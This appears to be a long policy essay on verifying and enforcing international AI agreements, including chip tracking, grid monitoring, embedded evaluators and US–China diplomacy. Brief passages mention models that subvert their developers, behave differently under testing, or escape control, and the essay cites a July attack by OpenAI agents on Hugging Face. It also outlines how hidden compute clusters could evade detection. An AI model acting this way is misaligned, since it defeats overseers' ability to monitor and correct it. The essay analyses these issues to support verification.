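The discount factor also covers the chance that the game ends. A minister who values next year at 95% of this year, but sees a 20% chance each year of losing office, has a δ of 0.76 and complies only if discovery takes two years or less. A state that expects to gain a decisive lead before anyone detects its violation has no reason to fear punishment. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) modelled a race with a large prize at the finish. They similarly found that developers who began safely and then copied their rival's last move did nothing to spread safe behaviour,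 though this strategy often sustains cooperation in ordinary repeated games.

### A ban that nobody could check

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans its members from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any action. Soviet objections to on-site inspection had long been an obstacle to arms control. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), the agreements of the early 1970s relied instead on satellites, overflight photography, seismographs and intelligence-gathering. Those methods can find a missile silo, but they are of little use for detecting a fermenter that produces biological weapons in a factory that also makes vaccines.

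The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its weapons programme. It set up Biopreparat, ostensibly a civilian drugs organisation, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials voiced suspicions within a year, but Soviet officials blamed infected meat. Firm evidence came only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. President Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992.

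The convention had taken effect in 1975, 14 years before the evidence arrived. If each period is a year, a government facing that delay would need a δ of at least 0.95 to comply. The immediate penalty was also mild, since Britain and the United States at first pressed Moscow in private.

The lack of inspections also left the Soviet side unsure whether the Americans were complying. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, but Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues did not believe him. In an assurance game, such doubt is enough to make a state cheat even if it would rather comply. Negotiators spent six years on an inspection protocol, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose commercial and defence secrets.

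### Finding chips and data centres

For now, AI is easier to police than biology, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity and can't be done in an ordinary building. Most verification proposals therefore start with the hardware, which they usually count in H100-equivalents, after a widely used Nvidia chip.

New chips are the easiest to track, because only a few companies can make them and their parts. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how inspectors at a handful of plants could record each chip and track it to a registered data centre. In the worst case, governments could halt production.

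The chips that already exist are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the data centres of only 15%. They expect that further tracing would still leave around a million chips unaccounted for. An international registry would therefore start out missing enough chips to run several frontier projects in secret.

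Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. One automated classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its test sample and missed all four below it. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten don't think inspectors could rule out the existence of even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if its owner were actively hiding it.

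Electricity records could reveal smaller sites. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, considers an evader who splits a training run among many small "islands" that exchange updates over the internet. An island of 16 H100s draws about 26 kilowatts around the clock, as much as 20 American homes. Only about 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States average more than 25 kilowatts, and few of those have such a steady load. Utilities already do similar work. British Columbia's power company compared readings from feeder lines and customer meters to find cannabis growers who were stealing electricity, and cut the theft by over 80%.

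An evader can hide an island behind the meter of a much larger customer, such as a factory. Inspectors would then have to visit possible hosts in person. Parshall estimates that in many scenarios, trying to find the network within two years would take roughly 30,000 visits a year, about as many as American workplace safety inspectors make. If cheating goes undetected for two years, the four-government model requires a δ of 0.71.

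Grid monitoring is much better suited to catching private evaders than to catching governments. A state that runs a secret project can falsify its utilities' records or build its own off-grid power plant, and Parshall leaves off-grid power out of the analysis.

### Checking what the chips do

Inspectors who know where the chips are still have to find out what the chips are computing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work:

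- Security features inside the chips could log what they run.
- Network taps could copy the data that passes between chips and compare it with the declared work.
- Power meters and other sensors could show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing that took place.
- Whistleblower programmes could protect and reward staff who report violations.
- Inspectors could interview staff and look for inconsistencies.
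- Intelligence agencies could use informants, intercepted messages and hacking.

Detection methods that depend on people could be used soonest. A defector exposed Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, and a frontier AI project also needs many skilled staff, any of whom might talk. But nobody knows how well these methods would work against a state that picks loyal staff and threatens their families. Baker and colleagues think a violator could probably get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress on them.

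| Method | State of development in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Satellite images of large data centres | In use |
| Grid monitoring | Utilities use it against power theft; its use for AI is a proposal |
| International chip registry | Proposal; the concentrated supply chain makes it feasible |
| Joint control of data-centre entrances | Proposal; nuclear arms control offers a precedent |
| Inspections under an AI treaty | Proposal |
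| Verification features in chips | Basic security features exist; reliable verification does not |
| Network taps and sensors | Research stage |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Ready for early use; results uncertain |
| Evaluators inside companies | In use at Anthropic and OpenAI, on terms agreed with each company |

Under joint control of entrances, both sides watch everything that enters or leaves a site, so that nobody can remove chips unseen. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) rates this as highly feasible within two years, because data centres already have fences and cameras. It is less confident about inferring activity from power use at sites that mix old and new chips, or AI chips with other kinds.

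### The draft treaty of November 2025

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) is the most detailed plan for combining these methods. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers superintelligence an extinction risk, and sets out the full text of a treaty that a coalition led by the United States and China would enforce. The treaty would limit the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, in a training run.

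| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Coalition authorities must approve and monitor it |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |

The ban would have covered DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, but existing models could stay in use.

Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips using supply records, power data, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the monitored chips. Better on-chip controls could later replace some of their visits.

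At the 16-chip limit, a cluster of H100s running at full rated speed performs about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. It would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years, and would take longer in practice because no training run achieves the full rated speed. A single unregistered cluster therefore poses little threat to the ban. But a hundred linked clusters, containing about $50 million of chips, could in principle pass 10²⁴ FLOP in a few weeks. If the operator hid them behind larger electricity users, training could finish long before a two-year search found them, and the operator could copy the model elsewhere.

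Limits on computing power also weaken as algorithms improve. Parshall estimates that algorithms now become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP now will take 10²³ in about two years, and a project that needs 10,000 chips will need only 1,000, which satellites can't reliably detect. Negotiators could keep lowering the limits, but each reduction would make violations harder to detect and enable more actors to commit them.

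The draft therefore restricts research as well. Parshall uses an estimate that algorithms would still improve by 50% a year under such a regime, so a tenfold erosion would take nearly six years instead of two. But an algorithm can be a few pages of text, so a research ban has to rely on interviews and whistleblowers. These are the treaty's least reliable methods, and it would need them to keep its most reliable methods effective.

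Scher and colleagues believe the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist. Koopmanschap and Barten are less confident about detecting hidden sites, which they think will be the first part of any such system to fail as the limits get lower.

### Why safety practices are harder to check

Complying with a limit on computing power doesn't show how carefully a developer tests its models. Shipping regulators had a similar problem when international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, because crews could exceed the limit unseen. Later rules required new tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, which inspectors could check in port. Ronald Mitchell found in *Regime Design Matters* (1994) that nearly all tankers followed the equipment rules despite the expense, while violations of the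 discharge limits were common.

Safety practices are harder to inspect than chips. An inspector can count chips, but has to judge whether a test was thorough, whether monitoring software covers every internal use of a model, and whether managers act on warnings. A company can also follow the rules during an inspection and relax afterwards. Baker and colleagues add that a developer can prove that it passed a required test and still be unsafe, because the test may not measure the danger.

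Outsiders also cannot rely on testing the finished model. Apollo Research, an AI evaluation group, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks come from models that a company uses internally before release, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

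#### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are the main attempt so far to check practices directly. Amodei called them the key step in making promises about the pace of AI verifiable, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. The idea built on earlier tests, described in the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* by METR, a non-profit evaluation group. In those two months, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

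Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". The team has six people and uses company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations, each with a narrower task.

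| Evaluator at OpenAI | Task |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months, to assess whether models try to subvert their developers and whether OpenAI would notice |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with access to its records |
| Transluce | Six weeks on site, to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests |
| Goodfire | Analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

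In September, Sam Altman had promised outside evaluators access like an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts it without OpenAI's advance approval. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

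The conditions on publication matter more for a treaty. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

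METR's work at Anthropic has already tested such terms. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff there from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. That disagreement with the host is a good sign. It became public less than four months after the date it concerned, which is fast for arms control.

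METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. This reason is commercially sound, but such redactions would be a serious problem for a treaty, because the evidence that would reassure a rival would often also help it catch up. Baker and colleagues hope that new technology will let inspectors confirm a claim without seeing the secrets behind it.

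Evaluators also depend on AI companies for access. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed the social ties. A law could give evaluators the authority of bank supervisors within one country, but a foreign government would still have to trust them or send its own evaluators.

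### Punishments that governments would carry out

The repeated-game condition assumes that the other three governments abandon the rule after a violation. But they would do better to expel the cheat and keep the rule among themselves. The cheat would then get about 40.2 as an outsider, more than the 32 it got by complying, so no discount factor would make compliance worthwhile if expulsion were the only punishment.

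Members can punish an expelled government by suspending benefits such as chip deliveries or access to advanced models. If those benefits are worth 12, the expelled government's payoff falls to 28.2, and δᵐ must be at least 0.86 to deter violations. This threat is more believable than that of a general collapse, but it works only on governments that are patient or expect to be caught quickly.

Threatened penalties that would also hurt the punisher have a poor record. In 2000 the WTO allowed Ecuador to impose sanctions worth up to $201.6 million a year in retaliation for the European Union's banana import rules. Ecuador never did, because tariffs on European goods would have harmed its own economy. Powerful offenders can also block a penalty. When France and Germany broke the EU's limit on budget deficits, EU finance ministers suspended the disciplinary procedure against them in November 2003.

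Han and colleagues included this problem in their race model by letting safe developers slow down a reckless rival by slowing themselves down too. If both sides lose the same amount of speed, and the rival stops completely, safe behaviour spreads throughout the range where developers face a dilemma. But the punishers also stop, and they always follow through because the model fixes their strategy, whereas a government could change its mind when the time came. The model also lets safe developers speed one another up, which in some conditions promotes safety without the over-regulation that punishment can cause. A treaty could do something similar by giving extra chips to members with good records.

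A permanent collapse is also a bad response to a false alarm. If inspectors wrongly accuse a member once in twenty years, the agreement will last twenty years on average. Temporary punishment keeps a false alarm from ending the agreement and gives up little deterrence. Suppose the other members discover a violation after one period, drop the rule for a fixed time and then restore it. A suspension of two periods deters cheating if δ is at least 0.62, and one of three periods if it is at least 0.54, compared with 0.50 for a permanent collapse.

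Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) found that communities with long-lasting rules for shared water, forests and fisheries usually punish first offences lightly and repeated ones more severely. The Montreal Protocol's members took a similar approach when Russia told them in 1995 that it could not stop producing ozone-depleting chemicals on time. They restricted its exports of the chemicals and tied foreign aid to its progress, and Russia ended CFC production in 2000.

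Members of an AI agreement could first demand an explanation, then carry out extra inspections, and then suspend chip deliveries. A state might try to avoid the harsher penalties by denying inspectors the proof they need. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty can define a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, so members could respond without proving what the state was hiding. The November 2025 draft includes much harsher measures, such as economic sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, disruption of dangerous projects. Disruption could mean sabotage or an attack, and a nuclear-armed offender might doubt that anyone would attempt it.

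### High compliance with undemanding treaties

*On Compliance* (1993), by Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, argues that states keep most of their treaty obligations, and that violations usually come from unclear wording, a lack of money or staff, or the time it takes to make changes. On this view, a treaty body should clarify the rules and help members that fall behind rather than punish them, because sanctions are expensive and seldom work.

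George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They accept that compliance is generally high and enforcement rare, but attribute this to how little most treaties require. They measure a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Governments choose which treaties to sign, so they avoid deep ones they cannot enforce, and the record consists largely of shallow treaties that need no enforcement. This record is therefore weak evidence that states would comply with a deep treaty without penalties.

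The four-government model shows the same effect. The gain from cheating on a common rule s for one period is (s − 1)²/2, which rises much faster than s.

| Common rule | Gain from one period of cheating | Lowest δ if discovery takes 1 period | 2 periods | 4 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| 8 | 24.5 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

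Every government would comply with a rule of 1 even without inspections, because each chooses 1 anyway. The Biological Weapons Convention was close to such a rule for the United States, which had already given up biological weapons. It required a much larger change from the Soviet Union, which wanted them and is the only party known to have violated the convention on a vast scale.

Chayes and Chayes are right that some violations come from a lack of capacity. Russia's trouble with ozone-depleting chemicals came largely from the collapse of its economy, and sanctions alone would not have funded the closure of its factories. A small country without AI experts might likewise fail to inspect its data centres without any bad intent. But shortages of staff and money do not explain Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, and the governments most able to break an AI agreement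 are also the best equipped to comply with it.

Negotiators can match the strictness of a rule to the speed of detection. In the model, if cheating leads to a lasting collapse, the strictest rule that members will keep is 1 + 14δᵐ, where m is the number of periods it takes to discover cheating. With a δ of 0.7, that is about 4.4 if discovery takes four periods and 7.9 if it takes two. If it takes only one, members will keep the best common rule, which is 8. Inspections that catch cheating sooner would therefore allow governments to agree on stricter rules, even if they trusted one another no more than before.

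## What the United States and China would each accept

Faster inspections do little good if one of the two leading AI powers refuses to sign. The governments in the four-government model are identical, but the United States is ahead of China in AI, and both care about who is ahead as well as about safety.

### Why an equal rule can favour one side

In *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988), the political scientist Joseph Grieco argued that states judge a deal partly by how much their rivals get out of it. In his formula, a state that gets V while its rival gets W values the outcome at

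V − r(W − V)

where r is how much it minds the gap. In the four-government model, the common rule of 8 gives every government 32, so there is no gap and r makes no difference. But suppose a rule gave the leading country 32 and the follower 20, perhaps because the follower had fewer people able to run the required tests. Without a rule each would get 7.5, so the follower would gain 12.5 by signing. It would still refuse if r were above about 1.04.

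Robert Powell argued in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) that a state has reason to worry about a rival gaining more from cooperation if the rival could later use the extra gains to attack it. If war would be too destructive to be worth starting, states can cooperate even when one gains more. How much China should worry about an American lead in AI therefore depends on what the United States could do with that lead against a country with nuclear weapons.

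A rule that treats both sides alike from now on can also preserve an unequal starting position. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five that the United States and Britain each kept, which roughly matched the existing balance. Japan's chief delegate, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted the ratio because Japan could not afford a naval race and would have fallen further behind in one. Other Japanese officers saw it as permanent inferiority. After they prevailed, Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and the limits lapsed two years later.

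The same calculation applies to AI. Suppose first place is worth 60 more than second, and a common rule keeps both sides in their current order while raising each side's payoff by 24.5, as the rule of 8 does. A follower with a 30% chance of overtaking gives up an expected 18 by signing, so it signs. At 50% it gives up 30 and refuses. The leader may also refuse if it hopes to extend its lead. If a decisive lead is worth an extra 100 to it, a 25% chance of one is worth 25, slightly more than the 24.5 it gains from the rule.

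If both sides agreed on the odds of the follower overtaking the leader, they could usually make a deal. When the follower gives up some of its chance of first place, the leader's position becomes safer, so the leader could compensate the second follower for the 5.5 it would lose. A deal is much harder when both sides are optimistic, because each thinks it is the one making the sacrifice.

Both sides showed signs of optimism in 2026. Asia Times reported that before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said China was "probably many years behind" in building its own AI chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

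The form of the rule matters between countries, as it does between companies. Because China is behind, it would tend to prefer a cap on capability, while the United States would tend to prefer a limit on how fast capability advances.

### How far a lead lets a country slow down

Dario Amodei has long argued that the democracies can slow down only as far as their lead allows. In an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, he called it "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if the United States held itself back. He proposed widening the lead with export controls on chips and using part of it to work on safety. If the United States was two years ahead, he suggested, it could perhaps spend six months making its own systems safe.

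The present lead is much shorter than two years. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) uses an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Using a quarter of that lead, as in Amodei's example, would give safety researchers less than two months. Slowing development instead of stopping it would not increase the total extra time available. At half speed, the United States would lose half a month of its lead every month, so the lead would last 14 months. American developers would make seven months of progress in that period, so the extra time would still be seven months.

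Amodei now wants an extra year or two for safety research. By his reasoning, the United States cannot provide that time alone, so it has to lengthen its lead or persuade China to slow down as well. In his November essay, he proposes both, asking the government to seek coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". Anthropic argues that democracies must lead to shape the rules for AI, and that they have a substantial lead in computing power.

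The calculation assumes that China's pace does not depend on America's, but some Chinese progress builds on American models. Chhabra (2025), who works on national security policy at Anthropic, told the Senate that Chinese laboratories use distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one, to stay "right on our heels". *America First*, an admittedly speculative online essay, suggests that slower public releases by American companies might therefore slow foreign ones too. If China slowed by half a month for every month that the United States gave up, a seven-month lead would allow 14 extra months. To test whether this is realistic, the essay proposes measuring how much of each foreign release depends on American models.

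Some safety rules would use up little of America's lead over China. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* points out that the best-known American bills mainly cover a few topics, such as making the largest companies disclose how they want their models to behave. A company can publish a document without delaying a model by months. Protecting the lead is a serious reason to limit a slowdown, but it is a poor argument against disclosure or outside audits.

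A more basic reply is that both countries share the risk of losing control of AI, and a lead doesn't protect either of them from it. Suppose each country has a 10% chance of losing control of a system if it rushes and a 2% chance if it is careful, and either accident would harm both. If both rush, the chance of at least one accident is 19%. If only the United States is careful, the chance is still about 12%, with most of the risk coming from China. If both are careful, it falls to 4%. The United States therefore has a selfish reason to want Chinese developers to have time for safety work, which is hard to reconcile with a policy of putting as much pressure on them as possible.

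Amodei would answer that carefully built AI is among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly, so it helps if the careful side is ahead. He also fears how an authoritarian government would use powerful AI, even if the government never lost control of it. The disagreement therefore depends on whether the leading country's AI could contain a rival's accident. If it could, a seven-month lead might be worth keeping. Otherwise, the lead protects the United States from Chinese power but not from a Chinese accident.

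Fortune (2026) reported in July on a letter calling for tools to verify a slowdown and hold all companies to the same rules at the same time. It also reported that some experts want a deal like those on nuclear arms, with verification and limits on both sides. Under such a deal, the size of the leading country's lead would no longer limit how much it could slow down, provided that neither side could gain too much by cheating.

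### When nobody can punish the winner

In the four-government model, a discount factor, δ, of 0.50 is enough to keep a government to the rule of 8 if the others would catch it after one period. Suppose cheating brings an extra 100 in that first period, because the cheat briefly dominates some market or weapon. The payoff from cheating rises from 56.5 to 156.5, and the required discount factor is

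(156.5 − 32)/(156.5 − 7.5) = 0.84

A patient government would still comply, because its rivals would eventually catch up and punish it for cheating. But if the lead is decisive, its rivals never catch up. A government that cheats and still gets more than 32 in every later period loses nothing by being discovered, so no discount factor is high enough to make it comply.

A government may cheat even if it is not confident of winning. Suppose a successful cheat permanently gets a payoff of 156.5 and a failed one gets 7.5. A government that cares about the future as much as the present will then cheat if it thinks its chance of success is above about 16%. Inspections can still help by catching the cheat before it has won, which makes success less likely, but punishment after it has won cannot help.

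It is uncertain whether AI could give anyone such a lead. Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that the leader would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could tolerate, which would require meeting several demanding technical conditions at once. They think it is "not at all clear" that this is possible.

But governments act on what they believe. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. The analysts treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. A Chinese official who thinks the same way about OpenAI or Anthropic may see a decisive American lead coming even if the US government has no plan for one. At worst, a government that feared for its country's survival might attack first, though researchers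 disagree widely about how likely that is.

#### Fear as a reason to sign early

The same fear can make both sides want an agreement, as long as neither knows who would win. Suppose a decisive lead is worth 100 to the winner and -150 to the loser, while a common rule is worth 24.5 to each side. Two evenly matched states would each expect to lose 25 from a race, so both would prefer the rule. A state would refuse the rule only if it thought its chance of winning was above about 70%.

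The time to sign is therefore before the likely winner becomes clear. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 was partly an agreement of this kind. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up most defences against each other's missiles when neither had one that could have changed the balance. By the time the United States left in 2002, the Soviet Union had collapsed and Washington saw more to gain from building defences than from limiting them.

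A seven-month lead may or may not leave enough doubt about who will win. If AI soon speeds up its own development, a small lead could grow quickly, and American officials might already think their chances are above 70%. Chinese officials would then be more eager to sign, unless they were equally confident of winning. But Patell and Guest note that governments afraid of falling behind may instead develop AI more recklessly. They have good reason to do so if they don't trust an agreement to stop their rival.

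### What each government has offered

The United States has consistently rejected global rules on AI. In February 2025 it declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, which China signed. In July the White House published an AI plan called *Winning the Race*, with a section on countering Chinese influence in international bodies. That September Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts at "centralized control and global governance of AI".

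China has called for global rules and proposed its own institutions. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 says that AI should always remain under human control, and supports risk-based testing and assessment. It also demands equal rights for all countries to develop AI, and opposes technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain, an evident reference to American chip controls. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered there. Asia Times reports that at the same conference a year later, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South.

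China asks for both safety rules and an end to the chip controls that it thinks keep it in second place. A country that is behind has good reason to propose this combination. Amodei and the US government, however, believe those controls make the US lead last. A proposal to "coordinate on safety" that leaves chips out of the talks may therefore seem neutral to Washington but one-sided to Beijing.

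China's concern with safety is more than a bargaining tactic. A Chinese standards committee's AI Safety Governance Framework, first published in 2024, covers loss of human control. Chinese regulators have required security assessments of many public AI services since 2023, when the United States had no comparable national requirement. Chinese researchers also follow the American debate closely. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai notes that Anthropic's proposal for a pause in frontier development came with strict limitations, and that Anthropic thought a pause by one laboratory would achieve much less than a joint one.

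#### The United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI. The 40 experts on the Independent International Scientific Panel are to write reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting of governments and others, with sessions planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Both bodies cover only non-military AI, and neither can bind a state.

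Even so, the United States voted against the panel when the General Assembly appointed its members in February 2026. Only Paraguay joined it, while 117 countries voted in favour. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes a growing gap between the two powers after that summer's meetings. The panel could still help a later agreement if both governments came to trust its description of the risks, since they would have to agree on what they were trying to prevent.

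#### The September summit and the hotline

The two governments have made more progress with each other than through the UN. In July 2026, Reuters reported plans for talks led by Bessent. At the time, the consultant Paul Triolo expected the two sides to try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first dialogue took place in September as part of regular trade consultations.

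Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. According to Sputnik's *白宫：中美两国元首同意将相关新兴技术称为“超级智能”，而非“人工智能”* (2026), he told Trump that the two countries compete in AI but have even more reason to cooperate, and should use their strengths instead of guarding against each other. He proposed that they work together to prevent misuse of AI and keep it under human control. Trump replied that AI concerned the future of humanity and that they should keep talking.

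The White House's fact sheet on the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another meeting by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirmed both. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

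*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are nearly identical except for the name of the technology. The White House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but the Chinese text still uses "AI". More importantly, Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither side has explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each would have to tell the other.

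#### Shenzhen

When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, while Xi asked for cooperation on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. AI chips and export controls were among the disputes the two leaders left unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

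The next day, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. This extends an understanding from November 2024, when President Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump also said that he and Xi had agreed to work out joint safety measures, according to RIA Novosti's *Трамп сообщил о договоренности с Си Цзиньпином о мерах безопасности в ИИ* (2026). Both accounts of the meeting come from the American side. Bessent added that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

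| Subject | United States | China | Commitment so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI rules | Rejects them | Calls for them, with a leading role for the UN | None |
| AI incidents | Agreed to a channel | Agreed to a channel | No public definition of a reportable incident |
| Military decisions | Humans must be involved | The same, according to Bessent | A political understanding with no announced inspections |
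| Advanced chips | Restricts sales and remote access | Opposes the restrictions | American rules, which Washington can change alone |
| Training of frontier models | No public offer of a joint limit | No public offer of a joint limit | None |

Neither government has publicly offered to let the other inspect its laboratories or to accept a penalty for breaking a rule. It is easier for China to express support for global governance while the United States is certain to block it, so nobody has tested how much China would accept. A specific offer would be better evidence than another declaration. For example, if the United States proposed equal limits on training, with inspections in both countries, China's response would show whether its concern for human control extends to its own developers.

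### Beginning with a narrow agreement

The nuclear hotline shows how a communication channel can develop into an obligation to share information. Washington and Moscow set it up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war.

The AI channel needs a similar list, which could start with an AI system that escapes its developer's control and attacks computers in the other country. The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents would be a useful test case because it did little damage but might have looked like a state operation if it had hit a Chinese company. Each side would have to disclose only that an attack was not deliberate, without revealing how it trains its models.

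A communication channel is also useless if one side doesn't answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Chinese officials may see refusing to talk as a way to show displeasure, so a firm duty to reply would be a bigger concession for China than it looks.

Narrow agreements suit unequal parties because they barely affect who is ahead. In the four-government model, a common rule of 2 still brings each government 6.5 more than no rule, and a government that cheats on it gains only 0.5. Rules against helping terrorists make biological weapons are also good candidates, since neither the United States nor China gains an advantage from a terrorist attack. But, as with other undemanding treaties, a government that reports accidents faithfully may still cheat on a limit that keeps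 it in second place.

### Sharing the benefits

A larger agreement would have to give the follower a reason to accept its position. The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons was openly unequal. It recognised five nuclear powers and required every other member to forgo nuclear weapons. In return, those members were promised access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers pledged to negotiate disarmament. Nearly every state joined, but India, Pakistan and Israel, which wanted the weapons most, stayed out.

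AI makes this exchange more awkward because chips, the most attractive thing the United States could offer China, also decide the race. If the United States supplied them without restrictions, the American lead would shrink with every delivery. It could limit the loss by allowing sales only to registered data centres open to inspectors, who would check that the chips ran models for users and did not train forbidden ones. It could also share results, such as new medicines, which would improve Chinese lives without helping China build a better model.

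The most ambitious way to share is a joint project to develop advanced AI. Finke lists this as one condition under which an agreement could relax its limits, because a single project would no longer have to trade safety for speed. But it would require cooperation on a possibly unprecedented scale, and the project could become powerful relative to the states that set it up.

### Assurances from the leader

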